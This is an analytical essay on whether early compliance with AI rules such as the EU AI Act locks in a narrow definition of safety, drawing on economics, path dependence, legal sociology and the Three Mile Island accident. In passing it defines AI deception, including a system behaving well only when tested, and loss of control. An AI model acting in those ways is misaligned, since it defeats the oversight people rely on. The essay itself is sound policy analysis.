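# Anticipatory compliance and whether it locks in early definitions of AI safety

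## The claim and how it is supposed to work

Anticipatory compliance means changing products, staff or procedures to meet a rule before the rule applies, or before anyone has settled its details. It is common wherever a law comes with a long notice period, and several such laws now cover artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is the European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, which sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and phases in duties for the companies that build and use them. Companies are usually right to prepare early. The worry is that companies that prepare for the first AI rules also adopt the idea of risk behind those rules, and that harms outside that idea get less attention later.

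Workday, an American company that sells hiring, payroll and finance software, has prepared for the AI Act early and in public. The Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, along with software used in other listed sensitive areas and software that serves as a safety part of a regulated product. Duties for the listed areas were originally due on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). An amendment has since moved them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, timetable last updated October 2026).

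Those duties do not bind Workday yet, but it describes itself as "already operating to an EU AI Act-ready standard". It checks AI systems before launch against criteria that follow the Act's list of high-risk uses. It has put human decision-makers at critical points in the workflow, extended its logs so that auditors can trace what a system did, and given customers fact sheets and notices about the AI in its products. It also holds a certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

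The Act relies on harmonised standards, European technical standards that give a product built to them a legal presumption of meeting the law, but many of these do not exist yet. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. *Leading with Values in the Age of AI Regulation*, an article by Scott on Workday's own site, relays advice from two Workday executives not to wait for perfect clarity and to test the programme against existing benchmarks, such as ISO 42001. Workday also helped shape the Act. Techzine's *Workday is well prepared for the EU AI Act, who will follow?* (2026) reports its corporate affairs chief as saying that the company had been talking to EU policymakers since 2019, and Workday lists the scope of the high-risk category and the logging duty among its topics. All of this evidence about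 Workday comes from the company, some of it in sales material, so it is better evidence of what Workday thinks its customers want to see than of how its software behaves.

The claim about lock-in takes off from cases like this one. It has four steps.

1. Legislators announce a rule. The rule carries a safety definition, meaning the set of harms that it counts as risk and the way it measures them, and that definition reflects what worried people at the time.
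2. Companies build to the rule before it binds them.
3. The definition hardens into lock-in: it stays in use because changing it has become costly, even though a better one is known.
4. Harms outside the definition get less effort than they would otherwise have had.

Any of these steps can happen without the next. A company may prepare early for a rule that legislators then easily rewrite. It may also operate under an outdated definition for decades while doing plenty of work on preventing harms it omits.

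Applied to AI, the claim is that early rules settled on bias and transparency and passed over autonomy, deception and loss of control. Bias is worse treatment of people because of a group they belong to, as when a hiring tool passes over women more often than equally qualified men. Transparency is a company's duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, or how it reached a decision, so that they can contest the result. Autonomy is a system's ability to take a long series of actions, such as running code or spending money, without a person approving each one. Deception is when a system leads users or developers into false beliefs, for example by behaving well only when it is being tested. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An auditor can measure bias in a hiring tool by counting decisions in a company's records. Loss of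 control has no comparable records, so researchers have to infer the risk from tests of what a system could do.

Bryan and Teodoridis, two business-school professors, come closest to stating the claim in print in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (2024). They examined the AI Act as the European Commission first proposed it in 2021. They found that the proposal, which ran to more than 100 pages, never used the terms "large language model", "transformer" or "generative", and that its high-risk category included education and law enforcement but put no constraint on systems that act independently. The early American state laws were narrower still. A Californian law covered undisclosed bots in sales and elections, an Illinois law covered AI evaluation of video interviews, and a New York rule covered bias audits for hiring. Bryan and Teodoridis argue that this pattern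 arose because policymakers at the time feared discrimination and the surveillance of citizens.

That is good evidence for the first step but not much for the rest. The Council and the Parliament changed the proposed Act before it became law, adding a chapter on general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can serve many tasks, such as large language models. Bryan and Teodoridis focus mostly on how premature rules affect experimentation and invention, and they do not measure how companies divide their safety work. The reasons to expect the later steps come from three older bodies of theory in economics and the sociology of law.

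### Effort moves to what the rule measures

American school reformers in the 1980s wanted to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents replied that teachers would then drill the basic skills on the test and drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a general model of this problem, in which one party, the principal, wants several things from another, the agent, but can measure only some of them. Paying for the measured ones makes the agent work harder and also changes how the agent divides attention among tasks. Earlier models had only one task, so the second effect could not appear.

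The logic carries over if the regulator is the principal and an AI company the agent. Let *a* be the company's effort on a harm that the rule measures, say bias, and *b* its effort on one that the rule leaves out, say deception. Each has some value to the company even with no rule at all, since biased or deceitful products lose customers. Set that private return at 1 per unit of effort for both. Let the cost of effort be

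C(a, b) = ½(a² + b²) + γab

where γ (gamma) lies between −1 and 1. The first part makes each further unit of effort dearer than the last. The second part links the tasks. When γ is positive, work on one makes work on the other more expensive, because both draw on the same people or the same budget. When γ is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper.

Now the rule arrives, or companies begin to expect it, and it adds a reward *r* for each unit of *a*: avoided fines, easier sales, a certificate to show to customers. The company chooses *a* and *b* to maximise (1 + r)a + b − C(a, b). At the best choice the return on each task equals the cost of one more unit of it, which is the condition that Holmstrom and Milgrom use too:

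a + γb = 1 + r

b + γa = 1

Solving the pair gives

a = (1 + r − γ) / (1 − γ²)

b = (1 − γ(1 + r)) / (1 − γ²)

With a reward of r = 0.5 the results are these.

| How the tasks interact | a before the rule | b before the rule | a after | b after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete (γ = 0.5) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| They are independent (γ = 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| They help each other (γ = −0.5) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

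(The levels are higher in the bottom row only because a negative γ makes all the work cheaper. The comparison that matters runs from left to right.)

When the tasks compete, effort on the unmeasured harm falls by half, from 0.67 to 0.33. This is crowding out, where a rise in effort on one risk causes a fall in effort on another. If the reward reached 1, the company would stop working on *b* altogether. When the tasks help each other, the same reward raises *b* from 2.00 to 2.33. The sign of γ therefore determines whether the reward lowers or raises effort on *b*, and the theory does not fix that sign. The middle row shows a milder outcome, relative neglect, in which the unmeasured risk gets no less effort than before but falls behind the measured one. Even in the bottom row, *b* ends up slightly behind *a*, so an observer who saw only that companies now put more effort into bias than into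 deception could not tell the three rows apart.

The sign of γ probably differs from one activity to another within a real AI company. There is reason to expect a positive γ because the same engineers run both kinds of test, on the same computers, before the same release date, and senior managers have limited time for safety of any sort. But some activities give reason to expect a negative γ. Workday extended its logs so that auditors could trace high-impact decisions, and a similar log would also help someone work out what an autonomous system had done overnight. The same goes for an incident-reporting channel or a manager with the authority to stop a launch.

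The model also bears on how hard a regulator should push. Suppose society values a unit of *a* at Va and a unit of *b* at Vb, while the company still gets only its private return of 1 from each. The reward that does most good overall is then

r = (Va − 1) − γ(Vb − 1)

If society values both tasks at 2 and they compete at γ = 0.5, the best reward is 0.5, the same as in the table, even though it halves the effort on *b*. Some crowding out can therefore be worth accepting. If society values the unmeasured task at 3 instead, the best reward on the measured one drops to zero. If both are valued at 2 but help each other at γ = −0.5, the best reward rises to 1.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the general form of this result and use it to explain why employers so often pay a flat wage even when they could measure part of the job. Their example is a builder remodeling a house. The owner could easily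 add a bonus for finishing on time to the contract, but it would draw the builder away from care and attention to detail, which the owner values more but can't measure.

The same paper gives two reasons to doubt a simple crowding-out story. First, Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for agents who do some work without being paid for it. Teachers teach some thinking skills anyway, and an AI developer may study deception because its own staff fear it. If those private reasons grow stronger as systems become more capable, effort on *b* can rise even while a narrow rule draws effort away from it. Second, they show that an employer can reduce this diversion by giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. Large AI companies can do something similar by running a compliance office apart from a safety research group. An extra bias audit then takes resources from the researchers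 only if it comes out of their budget.

This model is also limited because the company returns to its old division of effort as soon as the reward is gone. It can therefore explain a temporary shift, but the lock-in claim needs an explanation of why definitions persist.

### Why an early definition might stick

Economists usually begin that account with the typewriter. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David 1985) traces the keyboard layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent in 1867. The metal bars that carried the type in his machine jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession, so he rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. Remington, an arms maker, took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rival designs soon appeared that had no type bars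 to jam and could use more sensible layouts. One of them had a home row of ten letters that were enough to spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the start. He names three conditions. The first is technical interrelatedness, meaning that keyboards and typists' habits had to match. The second is economies of scale for the system as a whole. As more typists learned QWERTY, it became cheaper for offices to use QWERTY machines, and as those machines spread, typists had more reason to learn the layout. The third is that the investment in learning a layout was close to irreversible, because typists could not easily unlearn it. Manufacturers could easily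 change layouts by then, and they switched to QWERTY to suit the typists.

The mathematical model behind this is an urn that starts with one red and one blue ball. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red next time is two in three, and after two reds it is three in four. In this simple version, the proportions settle towards a stable mix that nobody could have predicted. David cites a theorem by W. Brian Arthur and co-authors for a stronger version, in which the advantage of being ahead keeps growing without bound. One colour's share then approaches the whole urn with certainty, and early luck largely determines which colour that is. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur showed how the same thing can happen with technologies that compete for buyers. Small events can permanently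 set the path of market shares instead of averaging out, which economists call path dependence.

David adds that if buyers look ahead instead of comparing today's costs, one system can win merely because they expect it to win. A company that prepares for an unfinished rule is in the same position. It picks the tests and categories it expects regulators, auditors and customers to use, which gives the next company a reason to pick them too. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) extended the argument from machines to organisations, and compared their internal channels and codes to long-lived capital equipment.

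On this view, a bias-audit template becomes more valuable when the auditor, the customer's purchasing form and the regulator all use the same categories. A certificate gets cheaper as more firms buy it. Staff who have spent five years learning one kind of test need time to become experts in another. The typewriter case suggests that if an early definition of AI safety persists, the likelier cause is the people whose training and livelihoods depend on it, rather than the software. A company can rewrite software quickly, just as typewriter manufacturers could retool.

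Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who have disputed this literature since 1990, accept that history matters but deny that it often does the kind of damage David describes. Their *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three situations that they think other writers run together. In the first, an early choice persists and does no harm, like the side on which a person first parted their hair. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known, and changing it now would not be worth it. They consider this regrettable but not inefficient. In the third, a better and feasible alternative was available and people failed to take it, so the loss was avoidable. They call this third-degree path dependence and find it very hard to establish in practice. They dispute the QWERTY story and the popular belief that the VHS video format beat a superior rival.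 They argue partly that an avoidable loss gives people a reason to correct it, since whoever gets everyone to switch can share in the gains.

David, in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, answered that the policy lessons of path dependence are subtler than the critics suppose. Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, restated their challenge after lawyers had used the idea in competition cases, most famously against Microsoft. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, may be the most instructive middle case. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, new lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another. The people involved lacked perfect foresight but understood the feedback well enough to try to lock in the gauge they preferred, according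 to a reviewer's summary of Douglas Puffert's history of the subject, relayed by Klein (2010) in *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*. Whether the gauges that won were efficient remains an open question.

The objection may apply less to law than to markets. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on law and economics (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998), reports that claims of harmful lock-in lack empirical support in private markets, but adds that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Liebowitz and Margolis also grant that path dependence may look self-evident in law, because courts follow precedent. Their main corrective to lock-in is weaker there as well. The owner of a better video format can cut prices to win people over, but the inventor of a better safety test has trouble selling it to a company that needs the certificate attached to the old one.

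But a legislature can require everyone to change at once, which nobody could do for the typists. The amendment that gave Workday sixteen more months to comply also added prohibited practices to the AI Act, which suggests that a list of harms can grow even after companies have begun to prepare for it.

The distinction between bad luck and avoidable error also matters for judging the people who wrote the early rules. If a definition drafted in 2021 is regretted five years later, perhaps nobody could have known better at the time. That defence only partly holds for loss of control, because philosophers and computer scientists had published warnings about it well before 2021, though few of those warnings included anything a regulator could have tested.

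### How company practice becomes the meaning of the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman used the term "legal endogeneity" for the process by which companies' own compliance practices come to define what the law is taken to require. She studied American civil rights law, which forbids employers to discriminate but for a long time gave them little guidance on how to show that they did not. *Working Law* (2016) describes how employers responded with anti-discrimination policies, training and internal grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from firm to firm as good practice. In time, judges came to treat these structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, often without asking whether they worked.

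The review essay *Let's Talk* (2019) applies Edelman's argument to financial regulation and identifies three conditions that feed the process: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers who interpret the law for their clients. It also separates two ways that powerful firms influence law. They lobby before a law passes, which is well known, but Edelman argues that they also shape it afterwards, by deciding what compliance looks like until their version becomes the accepted one.

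Edelman's other term, symbolic compliance, means adopting structures and documents that look like compliance without changing the underlying practice. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found something similar in data privacy. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) summarises his argument that users get weak protection because companies keep privacy staff at a distance from product decisions, produce extensive documentation, and follow laws that emphasise procedure over specific results. The paper's own interviews with 26 people who work on AI ethics in industry suggest that their remit is similarly narrow.

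Anticipatory compliance looks like a strong case of Edelman's process, because a law is usually most ambiguous in the years before its standards exist. Workday certified itself against ISO 42001 while the European standards were late. If enough companies do the same, the people who eventually write or apply those standards will find an established practice and an industry that doesn't want to pay for compliance twice. In Scott's article, Workday's executives make an optimistic comparison between responsible AI and privacy a decade ago, a niche concern that became part of building every product once the EU's data protection law arrived. Waldman was less positive about privacy, where he saw a great deal of paperwork.

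This argument depends on a different kind of rule from the two-task model, though the two are easily confused. The two-task model applies when a rule is precise, because a company can only chase a reward that somebody can measure, while Edelman's process needs a vague rule. A single law can do both at different times, first by leaving companies to guess and then by turning their guesses into a precise test. But critics who blame prescriptive rules (rules that say what a company must do or test, rather than only what result it must achieve) should note that one of the best-known theories of hardening attributes it to vague rules.

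A second difficulty is that Edelman and Waldman show companies handling a named harm superficially, but not neglecting an unnamed one. Symbolic compliance also takes little engineering time, so a firm that answers bias law with forms and policies has about as much left for work on deception by AI systems as it had before. The danger in that case would be false reassurance: managers, customers and judges may believe that a firm has dealt with AI safety when it has only produced documents. That could reduce attention to other risks, but through a different mechanism from the one in the two-task model, and researchers would have to study people's beliefs as well as budgets to detect it.

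### Whether to write the rule early

All of this makes early rules look risky, but waiting is risky too, as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society can steer a young technology easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that steering it is slow and expensive. Writers on technology policy call this the Collingridge dilemma.

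In *Regulating AI* (2025), Callander, a political economist at Stanford, describes the problem as a political race between regulators and industry. Regulators learn what a technology does mostly by watching an industry use it. But as the industry grows, it gains money, jobs and public sympathy, which give it the power to block rules by the time regulators know enough to write them. Callander also adds a source of lock-in that the typewriter story lacks. The first firms in a market are also the first to lobby, and they lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later firms copy that approach to avoid having political power turned against them, and other approaches go unexplored. Callander sees no redeeming features in this kind of lock-in, whereas lock-in from practice at least builds some skill. He is writing about technologies rather than definitions, but a company that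 has paid for a compliance programme has much the same motive to defend the definition behind it.

Bryan and Teodoridis are cautious about early rules. Regulators can restrict a technology in advance, withdraw it from the market later, or make its makers liable for harm. When nobody knows much about the risks, they argue, liability works better than restriction, and rules in advance should cover only harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. For example, regulators might limit the size of AI models to prevent danger. Yet Bryan and Teodoridis see growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to understand and to steer towards what users intend, in which case the limit would block a way of reducing that danger. They also point to nuclear power, where American regulators in the 1960s favoured the reactor types that were furthest along in development. Bryan and Teodoridis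 argue that this left the world with a design that was not the most promising even then.

Bryan and Teodoridis advise legislating against harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable, and leaving the rest to the courts. Bias in hiring meets all three criteria, but loss of control meets at most one. A legislator who followed this advice in 2021 would have written laws about bias and left everything else to the courts, which is roughly the outcome they criticise. Liability also works poorly for harm that nobody can undo. They partly allow for this. Citing work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman on irreversible harms, they suggest keeping AI out of places like nuclear plants until less dangerous industries have shown that people can control it.

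*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects to the demand that regulators wait for strong evidence of harm before acting. It gives examples of this demand being used against rules on both catastrophic risk and bias. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used it when he vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from advanced models. Jacob Helberg, then a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, used it to argue that AI discrimination had not been shown to warrant policy action.

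Their deeper complaint is that the evidence itself is biased towards whatever is easy to study. For instance, explicit prejudice in a language model is easy to spot and train away, but subtler associations survive the training. Standard tests show progress but often measure the wrong thing; Casper and colleagues cite a review which found that many tests of harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general ability. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. Companies have reasons to avoid putting bad news in writing, since lawyers routinely warn them that an engineer's worried email may turn up in court. Waiting for evidence would therefore delay action most on the harms that are hardest to measure.

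This is the two-task problem applied to science instead of companies. Both sides of the dispute fear that researchers will focus on what is measured, but they disagree about whether early law makes that better or worse.

Casper and colleagues respond to the dilemma by dividing rules into two kinds. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems. Process rules govern how developers go about it, for example by requiring them to register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They argue that ignorance can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the process rule produces the missing knowledge. They list fifteen process measures, all neutral about which risk matters most. A rule that requires developers to look for risks without specifying which ones does not lock in a narrow definition of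 safety. In February 2025 they gave the EU full credit for nine of the fifteen, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the AI Act is about bias and little else.

The obvious objection comes from Waldman, who blames weak privacy protection on this same preference for procedure over results. A duty to assess risk can turn into a template with headings that somebody chose. Casper and colleagues answer that documents change behaviour when outsiders can read them, and they want courts to be able to compare different developers' safety documents. Whether that is enough is an empirical question, but the judges Edelman studied also read the paperwork and found it reassuring.

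### Four tests

No published study appears to test the whole causal chain, in which companies prepare early for an expected rule, their preparation fixes a definition of safety, and they then do less work on some other risk. Such a study would be difficult because a researcher would need to know how much effort companies put into a risk they were not required to report, both before and after they began to expect the rule, and to estimate what they would have done without it. There is relevant theory, and historical and recent cases bear on individual steps. These cases can be compared by asking the same four questions about each.

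1. Did companies build early? A press release about readiness is weak evidence. Changed designs, new staff and certificates bought before the deadline are better. If companies moved only once the rule was binding, a definition may still have hardened, but anticipatory compliance did not harden it.
2. Was the definition narrow? The comparison has to be with what informed people already knew when legislators wrote the rule. A definition that missed a harm nobody had imagined is a case of bad luck. One that left out a harm which experts had described in print is a better candidate for avoidable error, though the drafters may have had no way to measure it.
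3. Did the omitted risk lose effort, or only fall behind? This is the difference between the top row of the table and the middle one, and most of the argument turns on it. Growth in spending on the measured risk settles nothing. The evidence has to be about the other risk, in money, staff, tests or injuries, and it may show that work there grew as well.
4. How long did correction take, and what set it off? Some laws contain a clause that forces a review, and others wait for a disaster. A definition that legislators widened within two or three years was hardly locked in. One that outlasted a known and affordable replacement by decades would be the thing that Liebowitz and Margolis say is so hard to find.

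## Nuclear power rules built around the largest pipe break

American nuclear power is the oldest of the cases and probably the best documented, because a serious accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 gave investigators a reason to read the regulator's and the manufacturer's files. The rule in this case set out how well a reactor's emergency cooling had to perform if the largest pipe in the plant broke, but the accident came from a valve that failed to close.

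### Large leaks and small ones

Water cools nearly all American power reactors. In a pressurised-water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, pumps push the water past the uranium fuel at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps it liquid at roughly 300 °C. The fuel sits in thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. Control rods can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, about 6 percent of full power at first and still around 1 percent after a couple of hours. In a big plant, 1 percent is nearly 30 megawatts. If the reactor loses this water, the cladding gets hot enough to react with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and more heat, and eventually the fuel melts.

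The course of a loss-of-coolant accident depends on the size of the break. The main pipes are up to about three feet wide. If one of them snaps, the pressure collapses and most of the water flashes to steam and escapes in well under a minute. Operators cannot respond usefully in that time, so the emergency cooling has to start automatically and refill the reactor.

With a small hole, the pressure falls slowly and may stay too high for the largest emergency pumps to push water in. Smaller high-pressure pumps have to replace the water that leaks out, perhaps for hours. That gives the operators time to find and fix the problem, but also time to misread it and turn the pumps off.

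### How the large break became the test

In 1962 the United States had six fairly small private nuclear plants. According to *Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004), a history sponsored by the nuclear regulator, General Electric offered a New Jersey utility a complete 515-megawatt plant in 1963 for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money on it. Westinghouse made similar offers, and by the later 1960s utilities were ordering many reactors, and larger ones.

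Bigger reactors hold more leftover heat. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had relied on the thick containment building to hold in whatever a damaged reactor released. It could no longer be sure that the building would survive a molten core in these larger plants, so it came to depend on emergency cooling to prevent melting. But in small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break before reaching the simulated core.

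The AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling in June 1971 and opened public hearings on them in January 1972. The hearings lasted about a year and a half and filled more than 20,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists, represented by the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, cross-examined the AEC's experts, several of whom had doubts themselves. The critics and the industry disagreed bitterly about whether emergency cooling would work, but both sides focused mostly on the same event, the sudden break of a very large pipe.

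The final rule appeared in January 1974 as section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations. It obliges a company to calculate what would happen in a loss-of-coolant accident and to show that the results stay within these limits:

- The cladding gets no hotter than 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).
- Oxidation nowhere consumes more than 17 percent of the cladding's thickness.
- The hydrogen produced is no more than 1 percent of what the cladding around the fuel could produce if all of it reacted.
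- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool, and it stays cool for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

Appendix K, an attachment to the rule, required the calculation to make pessimistic assumptions. It had to assume that the reactor started at 102 percent of its licensed power, that the leftover heat was 20 percent above the standard estimate of the day, and that the most damaging single failure in the emergency equipment also occurred. According to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026), the drafters understood that the temperature and oxidation limits were proxies for the real aim, a core that water could still cool. They wrote that aim into the rule separately to protect against kinds of failure they had not foreseen.

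The rule also covered small breaks. The current text, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* in the eCFR, requires calculations for accidents "of different sizes, locations, and other properties", and the 1974 version had similar wording. But under Appendix K's assumptions the large break usually gave the highest temperature, so it limited how much power a plant could produce, and engineers and lawyers concentrated on it.

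Two other features of the rule turned out to matter more. It defines a loss-of-coolant accident as the result of a pipe break, which excludes coolant lost through a valve stuck open. The calculation also allows for equipment failures, but not for operators switching off working equipment.

This case is only partly convincing as an example of anticipatory compliance. Licence applicants designed plants to the AEC's 1967 draft design criteria four years before the agency settled them. The cooling rule, however, came after companies had committed to much of the American fleet. The reactor that failed, Three Mile Island's unit 2, had received its construction permit in 1969. For plants like that, the 1974 rule meant new calculations and some adjustments. The case is therefore better evidence of how a definition becomes hard to change once it is binding than of companies preparing for it early.

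### What people already knew

Meanwhile, in 1972, the AEC had asked a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate how likely reactor accidents were and how much harm they would do. The Reactor Safety Study appeared in draft in 1974 and in final form in October 1975. Rasmussen's team traced many chains of events rather than picking a worst case. Each chain started with one fault and branched according to whether each pump or valve then worked and each person acted correctly. The team multiplied the probabilities along each branch. This method is now called probabilistic risk assessment.

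For pressurised-water reactors, the study estimated the chance of a large pipe break at about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, and of a break between half an inch and two inches wide at about 1 in 1,000. Small breaks and transients (disturbances such as a loss of the water that carries heat away to the turbine) could also end in a melted core. American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years of operation by early 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later concluded that, on the study's own figures, the country should have expected an accident like that one by then.

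The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, had some reason not to act on the study. An outside group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that the study had badly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. But Lewis's group also complained that the NRC gave too little weight to the study's findings on small leaks, transients and human error when setting its priorities.

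In September 1977, in a precursor to the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators saw the water level rising and wrongly cut back the emergency water. They were lucky that the plant was running at only 9 percent of full power and that somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

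In February 1978, thirteen months before Three Mile Island, the Babcock & Wilcox engineer Bert Dunn wrote an internal memo about the incident. He warned that if the plant had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have lost its water cover, with possible damage to the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers not to cut back the emergency water too soon. The memo stalled after colleagues in another department worried that his instructions might overfill the system, and the company sent customers no instruction before the accident.

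An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large federal utility, had each identified the same danger by early 1978, and nobody passed their analyses on to the plants either. The NRC published an account of Davis-Besse, but filed it under "valve malfunction" and left out that the operators had interrupted the cooling. One of its inspectors spent about five months trying to get his superiors to look into what the operators had done. A week before the accident, he finally went directly to two of the agency's commissioners, who took him seriously.

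### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to unit 2's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure of the cooling water. The reactor then shut down automatically, as it should have. When the pressure fell again, the valve did not close. A light in the control room indicated that it had, because the light was wired to the electrical signal to close the valve, not to the valve itself.

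The high-pressure pumps started automatically, as designed. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising, because the hole was at the top and steam was forming elsewhere in the system. The reactor had no gauge for the water level around the fuel. The operators were trained to fear "going solid", when water fills the system completely and leaves no steam to cushion a jump in pressure, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

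More than a hundred alarms went off in the early stages, with no way to silence the unimportant ones, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour behind. The leak continued for more than two hours before anyone closed the backup valve. By then, much of the core had been without water for long periods. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

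The damage at Three Mile Island far exceeded the limits that the 1974 rule set for the calculated accident. The rule allowed 1 percent of the cladding to react, but the commission estimated that between 44 and 63 percent of the zirconium had turned to oxide. Fuel in the upper part of the core may have passed 4,000 °F, well above the rule's limit of 2,200 °F. The commission could not establish how much fuel had melted, but engineers who opened the vessel in the 1980s found that about half the core had. The containment building still held nearly all the radioactivity, and the commission found that the main health effect was mental stress.

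### The Kemeny findings and an engineer's objections

The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that regulators and industry had begun with the natural question of what the worst equipment failure could be, and had studied it diligently. This led to a "preoccupation" with large breaks and a belief that if a plant could survive them, smaller breaks were not much of a concern. Because large breaks happen too fast for people to respond, studying them also drew attention to automatic equipment and away from operators. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC safety official, testified that his colleagues had seen the operator as "a force for good", so they considered it cautious to leave him out of an analysis.

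The Kemeny Commission also criticized the emphasis on compliance, writing that "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." It thought the regulations had become so long and complex that the effort of meeting them could itself harm safety. It also found that the NRC's licensing reviews concentrated on parts labelled "safety-related", and that the utility proposed the labels. At Three Mile Island, the relief valve did not have the label because there was a backup valve behind it, and the backup valve did not have it because there was a relief valve in front of it, so neither had to meet the NRC's design criteria.

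The NRC commissioned a second investigation from the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. His report, delivered in January 1980, also found that the industry's problems lay more in management and operation than in hardware. It recommended that the NRC look beyond its fixed list of design accidents and use risk assessment more.

The most useful challenge to the Kemeny findings came from a member of the commission, Thomas Pigford, a professor of nuclear engineering at Berkeley. He agreed with most of the report but thought parts of it were misleading. In *Supplemental Views*, he pointed out that engineers had already analysed and predicted small-break accidents of this type. He also rejected the suggestion that an emphasis on large breaks had left the operators unprepared for hydrogen. An analysis of a break of any size will predict a great deal of hydrogen if it assumes that someone reduces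 the flow of emergency water as much as the operators did.

Pigford seems to be right about the hydrogen, and this changes what the rule should be blamed for. Its main gap was the assumption that operators would leave the emergency cooling running, which would have been a problem for a break of any size. Small breaks exposed the gap because they gave operators time to intervene. Pigford wrote that safety analyses had not accounted for poor training and procedures, or for the operators' ability to defeat the safety system.

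His other point, that the danger was known, defends the engineers' science but makes the failure to act on it look worse. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms for lock-in, it makes the case less like bad luck and more like avoidable error. Warnings do look more convincing after an accident. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC must have received many memos about hazards that never caused one, and neither inquiry could say whether Dunn's would have stood out among them. But the remedy Dunn proposed was an instruction to operators, which would have cost very little.

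The commission had also complained that applicants only had to analyse "single-failure" accidents, whereas Three Mile Island involved several failures. Pigford replied that the name is confusing. The requirement covers at least three failures: a component failure, the loss of either all external or all internal power, and the worst further failure of an active part. He came close to the commission's view on compliance, but for a different reason. He thought the labels mattered less than the NRC's habit of imposing technically unreasonable rules and giving no credit for safety improvements, which encouraged companies to do only what the rules required.

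### Did the rule cause the neglect?

Designers had built plants to withstand a break in the largest pipe since the 1960s, before the large-break rule, and the AEC's critics also focused on large breaks at the hearings. Much of the timing therefore conflicts with the simplest reading of the Kemeny report, which is that the rule drew effort away from small breaks. The fear of going solid also had another source, which a different cooling rule would not have changed. The men in the control room that night had trained on Navy reactors, which are much smaller and produce far less heat after shutdown, so overfilling the system is a relatively greater worry.

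Neither inquiry showed that anyone cut work on small breaks to fund work on large ones. The AEC commissioned Rasmussen's study the same year the hearings opened. Dunn managed the Babcock & Wilcox group that did the emergency-cooling calculations, so the rule probably helped fund the expertise that spotted the danger. In terms of the two-task model, work on the measured risk made some work on the other risk easier. The Kemeny Commission found that the NRC gave "insufficient attention" to small breaks in its licensing reviews, which is closer to relative neglect than to crowding out.

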